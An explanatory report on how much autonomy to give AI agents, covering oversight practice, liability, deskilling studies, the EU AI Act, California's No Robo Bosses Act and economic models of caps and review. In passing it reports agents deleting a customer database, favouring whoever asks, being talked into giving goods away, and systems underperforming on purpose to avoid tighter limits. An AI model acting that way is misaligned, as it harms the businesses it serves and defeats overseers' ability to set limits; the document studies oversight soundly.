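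On the most complex tasks in everyday use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to an Anthropic study of autonomy cited by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff. This suggests that agents' questions are already an important part of supervision. The comparison doesn't measure how many of the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

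### What production teams do

The 2026 conference edition of *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews and a survey from April to November 2025. Besides setting the order of work in advance, the teams it studied restricted what their agents could reach. One company's agent investigates faults in its online services and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. A layer of software between the agent and the company's internal systems exposes only selected functions. Many teams released agents to their own staff first, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents served employees.

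Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops the agent from showing a clerk records she isn't allowed to see, but it often gives the agent more access than its task needs.

People checked the work in 74% of the deployed systems whose teams answered the question about evaluation. Some teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes in answers to which the model gave high confidence scores. Only one of the 20 case studies involved an agent that could explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

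The interviewees were mostly in the Americas, and the survey drew heavily on the researchers' own networks. Teams described their own practices, which nobody audited. The restrictions may have loosened since 2025 as models improved.

Vorwerck's interviews with three companies that use auto mode are more recent, though Anthropic chose them as success stories. Even these enthusiastic users make some decisions themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads every review of a colleague's code before Claude sends it, and the company's engineers block the most dangerous deletion commands outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. These exceptions match the sorting above, since a message can't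 be taken back once someone has read it and a mistake in live infrastructure can do great harm.

### Widening autonomy and narrowing it again

A new agent has no record to justify much autonomy, so organisations can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. A better model alone does not justify more autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the permitted level of autonomy to how much accountability the organisation will accept, and predicts that most applications will stay at the lower three of its five levels, where people at least watch the agent work.

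Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The initial design had an expert approve every email. As accuracy improved, the designers dropped this checkpoint and let the agent send documents itself, leaving the decision to an expert only when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. A misdirected document does limited harm because the recipient can notice the mistake.

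*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each skill. A refund agent might then handle broken goods alone while a clerk still approves late claims. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but demotion is automatic when quality falls. This asymmetry makes sense because delaying a demotion lets errors continue, whereas an unnecessary demotion takes up some of the clerk's time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) applies a similar rule to faults in computer networks. If the agent fails too often on one type of fault, it loses autonomy for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can return to recommending actions for people to carry out.

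The shop needs a threshold that detects real deterioration without causing frequent false alarms. Suppose a clerk checks 100 random refunds a week, and if three or more are wrong, a person must again approve every refund the agent proposes. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of this happening in any week is 1.4%, which means less than one false alarm a year on average. If the error rate rises to 5%, the weekly chance is 88%.

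The shop has to keep checking a sample after the promotion. Otherwise it would learn of errors mainly through complaints, and few customers complain about a refund they should not have received. The shop should also return to closer checks when the provider changes the model or the refund policy changes.

A weekly sample of 100 refunds can't justify autonomy for actions where a single error would be disastrous. If the agent makes such an error once in 10,000 refunds, the clerk has about a 1% chance of seeing one in any week. For those actions the shop needs a limit in the payment system or a person's approval, however good the agent's record looks.

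## Responsibility, skill and people's say in decisions

The kettle shop can limit its refund agent with spending caps and a payment queue, and stop it with an off switch. Its people can still lose human agency, because the off switch only lets them choose between the agent's way of handling refunds and no refunds. Neither suits a manager who would be more lenient about late claims. She has to notice how strict the agent is, know what she would prefer and be able to change how the shop decides.

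Being able to switch the agent off is also less useful once the shop depends on it. If the clerks who used to settle refunds have left, switching it off would leave 300 customers a day without an answer, which is more disruption than the manager can accept.

### Managers, workers and customers

A manager exercises agency mainly by setting the aims. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between choosing the goal, which only the human user does, and choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. The distinction is less clear in practice. If the shop tells its agent to treat customers fairly and never reviews the borderline cases, the agent's reading of "fairly" becomes the shop's policy. The manager keeps control of the aim only if she sees some of those cases and can correct the agent's reading.

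Workers may supervise an agent, work beside it or take orders from it. A clerk who supervises an agent has to understand its decisions well enough to disagree with them. The message "Refund refused, outside policy" doesn't give her enough information to do that, but the delivery date, the photograph and the customer's first email might. She also needs the skill to settle the case herself. A worker managed by an agent needs a way to contest its decisions about her, such as a warning for lateness on a day when her human manager had agreed to a later start.

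Customers did not choose the agent and can't switch it off, so their main way to influence a decision is to contest it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they can't see the reasons for it. They also need to reach someone with the authority to change the decision, rather than a clerk who can only repeat the agent's answer.

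### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments contradicted each other. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

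The clerk who approves 300 requests a day is in a similar position. If a harmful refund goes through, the log shows that she approved it, but not who set her limit of 90 seconds per request or who sold the shop the agent. The checkpoint makes her responsible for decisions she has little control over, and it may do more to protect the shop from blame than to prevent harm.

Operators can still be at fault. A fair test is whether a careful person in the same position would have caught the error. When nearly everyone misses the error, as in Anthropic's test with planted commands, blaming the operator is hard to justify.

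Reed and colleagues explain why responsibility is hard to place. Regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that they know the risks of what they do and can control them. Agents weaken both, and the knowledge that does exist is spread along a supply chain. For the refund agent, the chain might be:

| Who | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Its limits and known ways of failing | How the shop will use it |
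| The firm that built the refund agent on it | How it adapted the model | Faults the developer hasn't disclosed |
| The shop | Its customers, its policy and the harm an error would do | Weaknesses introduced further up the chain |
| The customer | What happened to her | Nearly everything else |

The shop may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or has not noticed it. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so no supplier could have found them alone. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented, while the firm that uses the agent remains primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the project, but its interests are unlikely to explain this conclusion, because as an AI supplier it would probably face more duties under the proposal.

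Dividing responsibility could leave a customer chasing three companies that each blame the others. Making the shop primarily responsible avoids this, because the customer claims from the shop, and the shop can try to recover the money from its suppliers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

An early ruling on company liability, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this approach. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not accept claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

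Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

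The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and did not issue a refund or sign a contract. The ruling is still a warning that a company can't expect to escape a claim by treating its software as a separate party.

Harder cases will involve agents that act. According to Reed and colleagues, whether the law holds people responsible for the failure of a machine or a human agent depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. The defence that nobody could have foreseen the failure gets weaker as more incidents become public. After the news about Replit, a company that gives an agent write access to its only customer database can hardly call a deletion unforeseeable.

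Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on contracts made by automated systems, which countries can adopt as a template. It makes the user of such a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was not acting as intended. Under such a rule, an ordinary customer could rely on a price the agent quoted, but someone who took advantage of the agent by talking it into giving away a games console might have to return the console.

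### What a named owner needs

Organisations often respond to unclear responsibility by naming a person who answers for the agent. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission, similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

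The chart shows who the owner is but not what she can do. She needs to know what the agent did, including which claims it refused, and what faults its suppliers know of. She also needs time. If the clerk in the kettle shop owns the agent and has two hours a day for checking, she can examine 40 of the 300 requests properly at three minutes each. The shop can accept that, but it can't then claim that she reviewed the other 260.

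Above all, the owner must be able to refuse requests without being penalised. If her manager judges her by the length of the queue, every request she holds back counts against her, while a bad approval may never come to light. A company can test this by asking whether an owner has ever paused an agent over the objections of a colleague who wanted the work done, and what happened to that owner afterwards. An owner who lacks information, time or the power to refuse is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

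### Keeping the skill to take over

An owner can take over from an agent only if she still knows how to do the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors at four centres in Poland had lost skill. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

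The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

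That is far from certain, because the study was observational and a change in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the marks on the screen, in which case the loss might reverse quickly once they worked without AI again.

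People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior developers programming tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). They randomly chose which developers could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

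The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But the developers chose their own approach, so the more motivated learners may simply have asked more questions. The experiment tested people on the same day, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

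Both studies concern AI assistance, with doctors still holding the instrument and developers still having to finish the program, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. It seems reasonable to expect a greater loss of skill when an agent does the whole job, since a clerk who only approves refunds gets no practice at deciding them. But deciding refunds is easier to relearn than colonoscopy, and some skills, such as long division in most offices, are not worth preserving.

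If a shop wants to keep the skill, somebody has to go on using it. If clerks settle 5% of the 300 daily cases from start to finish, at ten minutes each, they spend two and a half hours a day that the shop could otherwise have saved. Keeping control requires that time, but a manager who compares only the cost per refund will be tempted to cut it.

### What workers want to keep

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 of the tasks they do. Workers said whether they wanted AI to automate a task and rated how much human involvement it should have on the paper's Human Agency Scale.

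| Level | How the task gets done |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI does it alone |
| H2 | AI does it with a little human input |
| H3 | A person and AI work as equal partners |
| H4 | AI needs substantial human input |
| H5 | AI can't do it without continuous human involvement |

Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, so they were not simply defending their jobs. Many wanted to hand off repetitive work and spend the time on something more valuable. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary.

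The experts judged what AI could do, while the workers said what they would like, so neither group was necessarily wrong. The answers date from early 2025, and the workers might now think differently about tasks that agents have since become good at. The workers also didn't have to give anything up when they stated a preference in the survey.

### An experiment in which control had a price

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what people choose when keeping control may cost them money. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips. Each player knew what the chips were worth to her, but not what they were worth to the others. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each player's bonus depended on how much she gained.

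Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could not change or veto the move. Using the AI was optional on every turn.

The table shows what people said they would choose for another game and how much their groups gained. A score of 1 is the most a group could gain by trading, and groups without AI averaged 0.537.

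| Form of help | Would choose it again | Change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

People preferred the advisor by a wide margin, although groups with the delegate did best, about 16% better than groups without AI. One player wrote that the advisor helped and added, "I still have full control."

The evidence supports the preference well, but not the financial gain. According to the paper's summary, only the delegate significantly increased the groups' gains. The p-value was 0.033, but correcting for the testing of three forms of help raises it to 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI, though Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and the workings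 of the game were the same.

They attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 30.5% changed their offer, and players stuck to their decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

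The filter cannot be the whole explanation, because accepted offers made with AI help were worth about as much to the two sides with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The larger difference was in offers that people made by hand, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Perhaps the delegate's proposals encouraged everyone to trade more boldly. The researchers also suspect that good bargainers chose to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control completely. In simulated games where AI made every move, groups scored 0.595, no better than the 0.621 scored by groups that used a delegate for about half of their offers.

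The advisor and the coach also had a practical handicap. The model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to think. With the delegate, players didn't need that time because it acted for them.

### Is control worth what it costs?

If the gain from delegating is real, a person who insists on deciding for herself may also cost other people money, because she makes them worse offers. The experiment gives some support to this. In delegate games, even players who never used the AI for an offer gained 22% more than players in games without AI, though this result is also not statistically significant.

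Control can also be valuable in itself. People cook, drive and choose their own presents when others could do it better, and this isn't usually considered a mistake. If a player would rather earn a little less and make her own decisions, her score measures only part of what she got from the game. But the instructions deliberately left out that the AI was a better trader than most people, so the players' choices can't show how much money they would knowingly give up for control. The researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with players who have seen the AI's record.

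Control also has practical uses that a short game leaves out. An employee who lets an agent negotiate a contract may have to answer for a mistake she never saw, so Zhu and colleagues call it rational for her to keep control of the decision. People in the earlier experiment also favoured swapping chips one for one. Such offers give up some potential gains, but they can build trust between colleagues who will deal with each other for years. The players were strangers under names such as Bear and Bird, and had no reason to build a relationship.

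The argument for leaving people in control because they value it is strongest when they are deciding about their own affairs and bear the consequences themselves. It is weaker for a clerk who enjoys settling every refund by hand while customers wait until Monday, and weaker still for a manager who enjoys being in charge. A customer who wants a person to reconsider her case is asking for control over something that affects her, so the shop can't dismiss her request as a preference for inefficiency.

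### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some legislators have decided that people should keep a say whatever it costs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which applies to high-risk systems. The system's provider must design it so that the people who oversee it can

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
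- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Only the last of these is an off switch. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

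These high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, under a regulation that governments approved in June 2026.

Gardhouse and colleagues show in detail that the Act fits agents poorly. Most of its duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, which depends largely on its intended use. An agent that helps decide who gets a university place probably qualifies, but one that handles refunds for kettles probably doesn't. The EU also wrote the Act assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. But an agent can take on new tasks and tools from one day to the next, and its maker, the firm that adapts it and the organisation that uses it need information from each other that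 they may not share.

Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules unsuited to systems meant to work largely without people. The wording of Article 14 illustrates the problem. A person can disregard or override a recommendation before acting on it, but once an agent has sent an email, she can no longer disregard it and may be unable to reverse it. The Act requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, which could justify stricter measures for agents, such as a delay before an action takes effect. But it leaves providers and users to work out those measures. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also modest, because people who know about the bias can still approve bad requests.

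The Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation what part AI played in it and what the main elements of the decision were, as set out in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but only when the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. A customer who lost money on a kettle would have to rely on ordinary consumer law and the shop's complaints procedure.

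### California's law on firing by algorithm

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that, from 1 July 2027, employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the ban too broadly, reporting that employers may not rely on AI to decide to fire someone.

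If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. The employer must not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed the decision and whom to contact with questions. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

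This is closer to what a worker needs than an off switch, because it gives her something to dispute and someone to dispute it with. It also requires the reviewer to look at evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), rubber-stamping the system's decision will not satisfy the law. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue in court about how much reliance on the system triggers the duty to corroborate.

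The law also gives workers no right of their own to sue. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, names the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as its enforcers. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that saves $50 by skipping a proper review would still expect to save money overall if it thought fewer than one in ten such cases would lead to a penalty. However, prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal costs, and the National Law Review article predicts that workers will try to bring claims under another California law that lets them enforce the labour code. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules.

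Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. It would also have required employers in most cases to tell people before using a system, when they might still have influenced its use.

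The new law would probably cover the dismissal that the agent Luna recommended at its San Francisco shop if it happened after July 2027. Andon Labs could easily have corroborated the recommendation from the attendance records, but would also have had to send the written notice. The law would not cover Luna's hiring decisions, although California's separate regulations against discrimination by automated systems might.

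## How much to delegate

Within the law, the kettle shop can let an AI agent settle all, some or none of its refunds. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, usually that of a manager deciding how much to delegate to a subordinate. They call the subordinate an "agent", but we use "delegate" here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

### A delegate who knows more but wants something else

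Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the classic model of delegation to the economist Bengt Holmström, who published it in 1977. In the model, a manager has to make a decision that depends on a fact she can't observe. Her delegate can observe it, but he wants a somewhat higher decision than she does. If she gives him more freedom, the decision makes better use of what he knows, but he can also push it higher than she would like.

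Suppose the kettle shop also sells coffee machines for £100 and pays partial refunds for damage. The right refund is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100, which is scaled to a number between 0 and 1. In the model, the loss is the square of the error, so overpaying by £40 is four times as bad as overpaying by £20, and underpaying is as bad as overpaying by the same amount.

If nobody looks at the damage, the shop does best by paying everyone £50. Its expected loss is then the variance of the right refund, σ² = 1/12, or about 0.0833. An agent that looks at the damage pays the right amount plus a constant bias, b, plus a random error that averages zero and has variance s². Its expected loss is b² + s², so the shop should delegate if

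b² + s² < σ².

Suppose the agent overpays by £20 on average (b = 0.2). An upward bias is plausible because Anthropic's shop agent tended to favour whoever was asking.

| Size of the random error, s | Loss if the agent decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | Delegate |
| 0.15 (£15) | 0.0625 | Delegate |
| 0.25 (£25) | 0.1025 | Pay everyone £50 |

The two choices are equally good when s is about £21, so the shop can accept up to that much inconsistency from this agent. It could accept up to £29 from an agent with no bias. It could accept much less if the cases were more alike. If the right refund always lay between £40 and £60, σ² would be only 0.0033, and an agent that overpaid by £20 would be worse than a flat £50 refund even with no random error.

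Bias and random error need different remedies. Averaging the results of two independent runs halves s², so the agent in the last row would have a loss of 0.071 and become worth using. But averaging doesn't reduce bias or cancel out mistakes that the runs share. The shop can't use pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts, to tell which problem it has, because pass^k counts both kinds of error as failures.

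The rule compares using the agent with deciding refunds without examining the damage. If a clerk can examine the damage and get the refund right, the shop has to compare the cost of the agent's errors with the clerk's wages instead.

### Advice, vetoes and rubber stamps

The manager could also keep the decision and ask the delegate for advice. But a delegate who wants higher refunds has a reason to exaggerate the damage, and a manager who knows this will discount his report, so some of his information is lost. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that the manager does better to delegate than to ask, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

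*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the result on vetoes. In its model, a veto beats delegation at any level of conflict if it makes the delegate drop poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and such projects are common enough.

Both results depend on the delegate anticipating the manager's response. A refund agent may not anticipate the clerk's refusals if nothing in its training or context concerns them. Her veto is then worth the value of the errors she catches, minus the cost of her time. But if a developer trains the agent to get its proposals approved, it may learn to exaggerate too.

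A veto may also be worth less than it appears. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, the manager learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the delegate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite option, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth α × B to her on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

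E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose B is £100, e is 0.9, and the manager retains the right to overrule every proposal.

| | Informed in half of cases | Informed in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the delegate effectively decides | 45% | 81% |
| Manager's gain if α = 0.9 | £90.50 | £82.90 |
| Manager's gain if α = 0.5 | £72.50 | £50.50 |

An overloaded manager thus hands over most decisions without changing anyone's formal powers. This does her little harm if the delegate wants nearly the same things as she does, and a good deal of harm otherwise. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an uninformed manager is right to rubber-stamp the delegate's proposals, because choosing without information could be worse. A clerk with 90 seconds per request may therefore be right to approve it, and telling her to be stricter would not help unless she also gets more time or better information.

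Aghion and Tirole argue that a main benefit of giving up formal authority is that the delegate works harder to gather information when nobody can overrule them. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. A language model doesn't make less effort because someone overruled it last week, so an organisation has less to gain from giving up its right to overrule the model.

Ball and Gao study a delegate who has to make an effort to learn the facts. If his bias is small enough, the manager should forbid very high decisions and those close to the one he would make if he stayed uninformed. This gives him more reason to learn the facts. The shop can get the same result from software more simply by keeping the payment tool locked until the agent has opened the photograph.

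### Why a cap can beat both trust and refusal

The shop can also let the agent set refunds up to a limit, instead of giving it full control or paying a flat £50. Suppose the coffee-machine agent has no random error but still overpays by £20, and the payment system limits it to £80. When the right refund is below £60, the limit changes nothing. When the right refund is £60 or more, the agent pays exactly £80. The right refunds in that group run from £60 to £100 and average £80, so £80 is the best single payment for the group.

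With the cap, the agent still overpays by £20 in 60% of cases, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. In the other 40%, the error lies somewhere between £20 too much and £20 too little, which adds about 0.005. The cap therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.040 to about 0.029, although it makes the agent underpay customers whose machines are badly damaged.

For any bias between 0 and 0.5, the best cap in this example is 1 − b, and the loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

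| Bias | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 0.010 | £90 | 0.009 |
| £20 | 0.040 | £80 | 0.029 |
| £30 | 0.090 | £70 | 0.054 |
| £40 | 0.160 | £60 | 0.075 |

Paying a flat £50 gives a loss of 0.083. An agent that overpays by £30 or £40 does worse than that if the shop lets it decide freely, but better if the shop caps its payments. If the agent overpays by £50, the best cap is £50, which leaves the agent nothing useful to decide.

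The shop could also send every case that reaches the cap to a clerk. If she always got the refund right, the loss would fall further, from 0.029 to 0.024, but she would have to examine 40% of the cases. Most of the combined improvement comes from the cap, which costs almost nothing to run.

Spending limits of this kind are common in organisations, and theory gives some reason for them. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) models a manager who deals with one delegate after another. When the delegates' bias is small, she does best by letting them decide up to a threshold.

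*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies caps to AI systems and derives the same limit of 1 − b. It also examines whether evaluating the systems first allows better caps. In its model, the principal can safely give looser caps to systems with better results if those systems are less biased. If they are more biased, evaluation is no better than one cap for all, because systems can do badly on purpose to avoid a tighter cap.

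### Where AI agents depart from the model

The manager in the classic model knows the delegate's bias, but an organisation that buys an AI agent has to estimate it. That is possible only where somebody can work out the right answer. If a clerk independently settles 100 of the coffee-machine cases and the agent's random error is £15, the average difference between their answers gives the bias to within about £3. For judgements such as what counts as a fair exception to a policy, two clerks may disagree, which would leave no agreed answer to compare with the agent's.

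Instructions also leave out some of what the organisation wants. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said whether any method is acceptable or when the agent should check with them. A manager could use a bonus, closer monitoring or the threat of legal action to bring an employee's actions closer to what the organisation wants. Kolt argues that these measures may not work on AI agents, which make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale people can't follow.

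An agent's bias can also change from case to case. If it pays £20 too much to customers who argue and £20 too little to those who don't, and the groups are equally large, its average bias is zero but its loss is still 0.04. A cap doesn't help the customers who are underpaid. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies limits drawn at random, calls constant bias a more restrictive assumption in economic terms than squared loss. It also notes that a varying bias may call for lower limits as well as upper ones. The shop could set a minimum payment for each type of damage.

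The bias is even harder to know when the agent passes work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that those agents may act for other people or companies and have aims that the delegator doesn't know.

All this favours deciding task by task what to delegate. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if she completely trusts its beliefs and its values are almost the same as hers. Delegating a particular decision requires less. The paper also shows that an agent with imperfect values can be the better choice if it can do more.

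Suppose a shop's clerk settles 40 refunds a day without error, while an agent settles 300 and gets 5% wrong. If a correct refund is worth £5 to the shop and a wrong one costs £20, the clerk's work is worth £200 a day and the agent's is worth £1,125 (285 × £5 − 15 × £20). If a wrong refund cost £200 instead, the agent would lose the shop £1,575 a day.

### When a review is worth its cost

Once the organisation has chosen a task and set the limits, it has to decide whether a person should check each action. A single review is worth its cost if

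q × d × L > c,

where q is the share of actions that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L is the average loss from an error and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose a retailer's agent pays suppliers' invoices. It gets 2% of payments wrong, each error costs $500 on average, and reviewing a payment costs $3. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per payment, more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, saves $1.36, less than the review costs. The review breaks even if the reviewer catches 30% of the errors. Reviewers may catch a different share of bad invoices than of dangerous commands, so the retailer should plant some false invoices to measure its own rate.

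A more expensive review can therefore be better value. If doubling the spending on a reviewer's time to $6 raised d from 13.6% to 80%, a loss of $1.64 per payment would become a gain of $2. The rule leaves out the cost of correct payments that the reviewer wrongly holds up, so d must be slightly higher than the rule suggests for review to be worthwhile.

The retailer can also reduce L. If delaying each payment for a day lets it recover most mistaken ones, the average loss might fall from $500 to $50.

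| Arrangement | Cost of review | Expected loss | Total per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | $3 | $8.64 | $11.64 |
| Reviewer catches 80% | $3 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| No review, loss cut to $50 | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00, plus the cost of the delay |

The delay beats even the good reviewer as long as it costs less than $4 per payment. It also doesn't depend on anyone's attention, which is often the least certain part of the calculation. Once L is $50, a $3 review costs more than it saves, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $1. If an action can't be undone and a cap would defeat its purpose, as with a letter of dismissal, the organisation has to raise d or keep the decision for a person.

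### Rare, large losses

An average loss of $500 per error can come from errors with very different costs. If 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $100 each, and one costs $400,000 because the agent pays a forged invoice for a large order, the average is about $500.

If the retailer makes 10,000 payments a year, it can expect 200 errors, with an 82% chance that none of them causes a large loss. In a year without one, the average recorded loss is $100 per error, so even a perfect reviewer would appear to save only $2 per payment, less than the $3 the review costs. A manager who relied on the records would cancel the review. There is a 37% chance of five years without a large loss, and each of those years would seem to confirm the manager's decision.

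The value of d also changes, because the saving depends on the share of losses a reviewer prevents, not the share of errors she catches. A reviewer who catches 80% of the small errors but misses the forged invoice saves only $1.60 per payment.

The retailer can deal with the large losses separately. If 1% of payments are big enough to lose $400,000, a thorough $30 check on each of those costs an average of $0.30 across all payments. If the check catches 80% of the forgeries, it saves 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.8 × $400,000 = $6.40 per payment. The retailer can pick out the large payments because each invoice states its amount. It would be harder for software to recognise the one command in a thousand that deletes a customer database.

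An average is also only a useful guide if the organisation survives to make the next 10,000 payments. A company with $300,000 in the bank can't use future savings to cover a $400,000 loss, so it needs a hard limit or insurance even if leaving the agent alone is better on average. Anthropic found that most agent actions in its records were low-risk, but it cautions that a single error can still have serious consequences and that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest uses.

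### The argument over full autonomy

Some researchers want a fixed limit on autonomy, whatever the expected benefits. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks increase as people cede more control to an agent. They examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values and found that the risks grow for safety, security and privacy, while for some values, including efficiency, both benefits and risks grow. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

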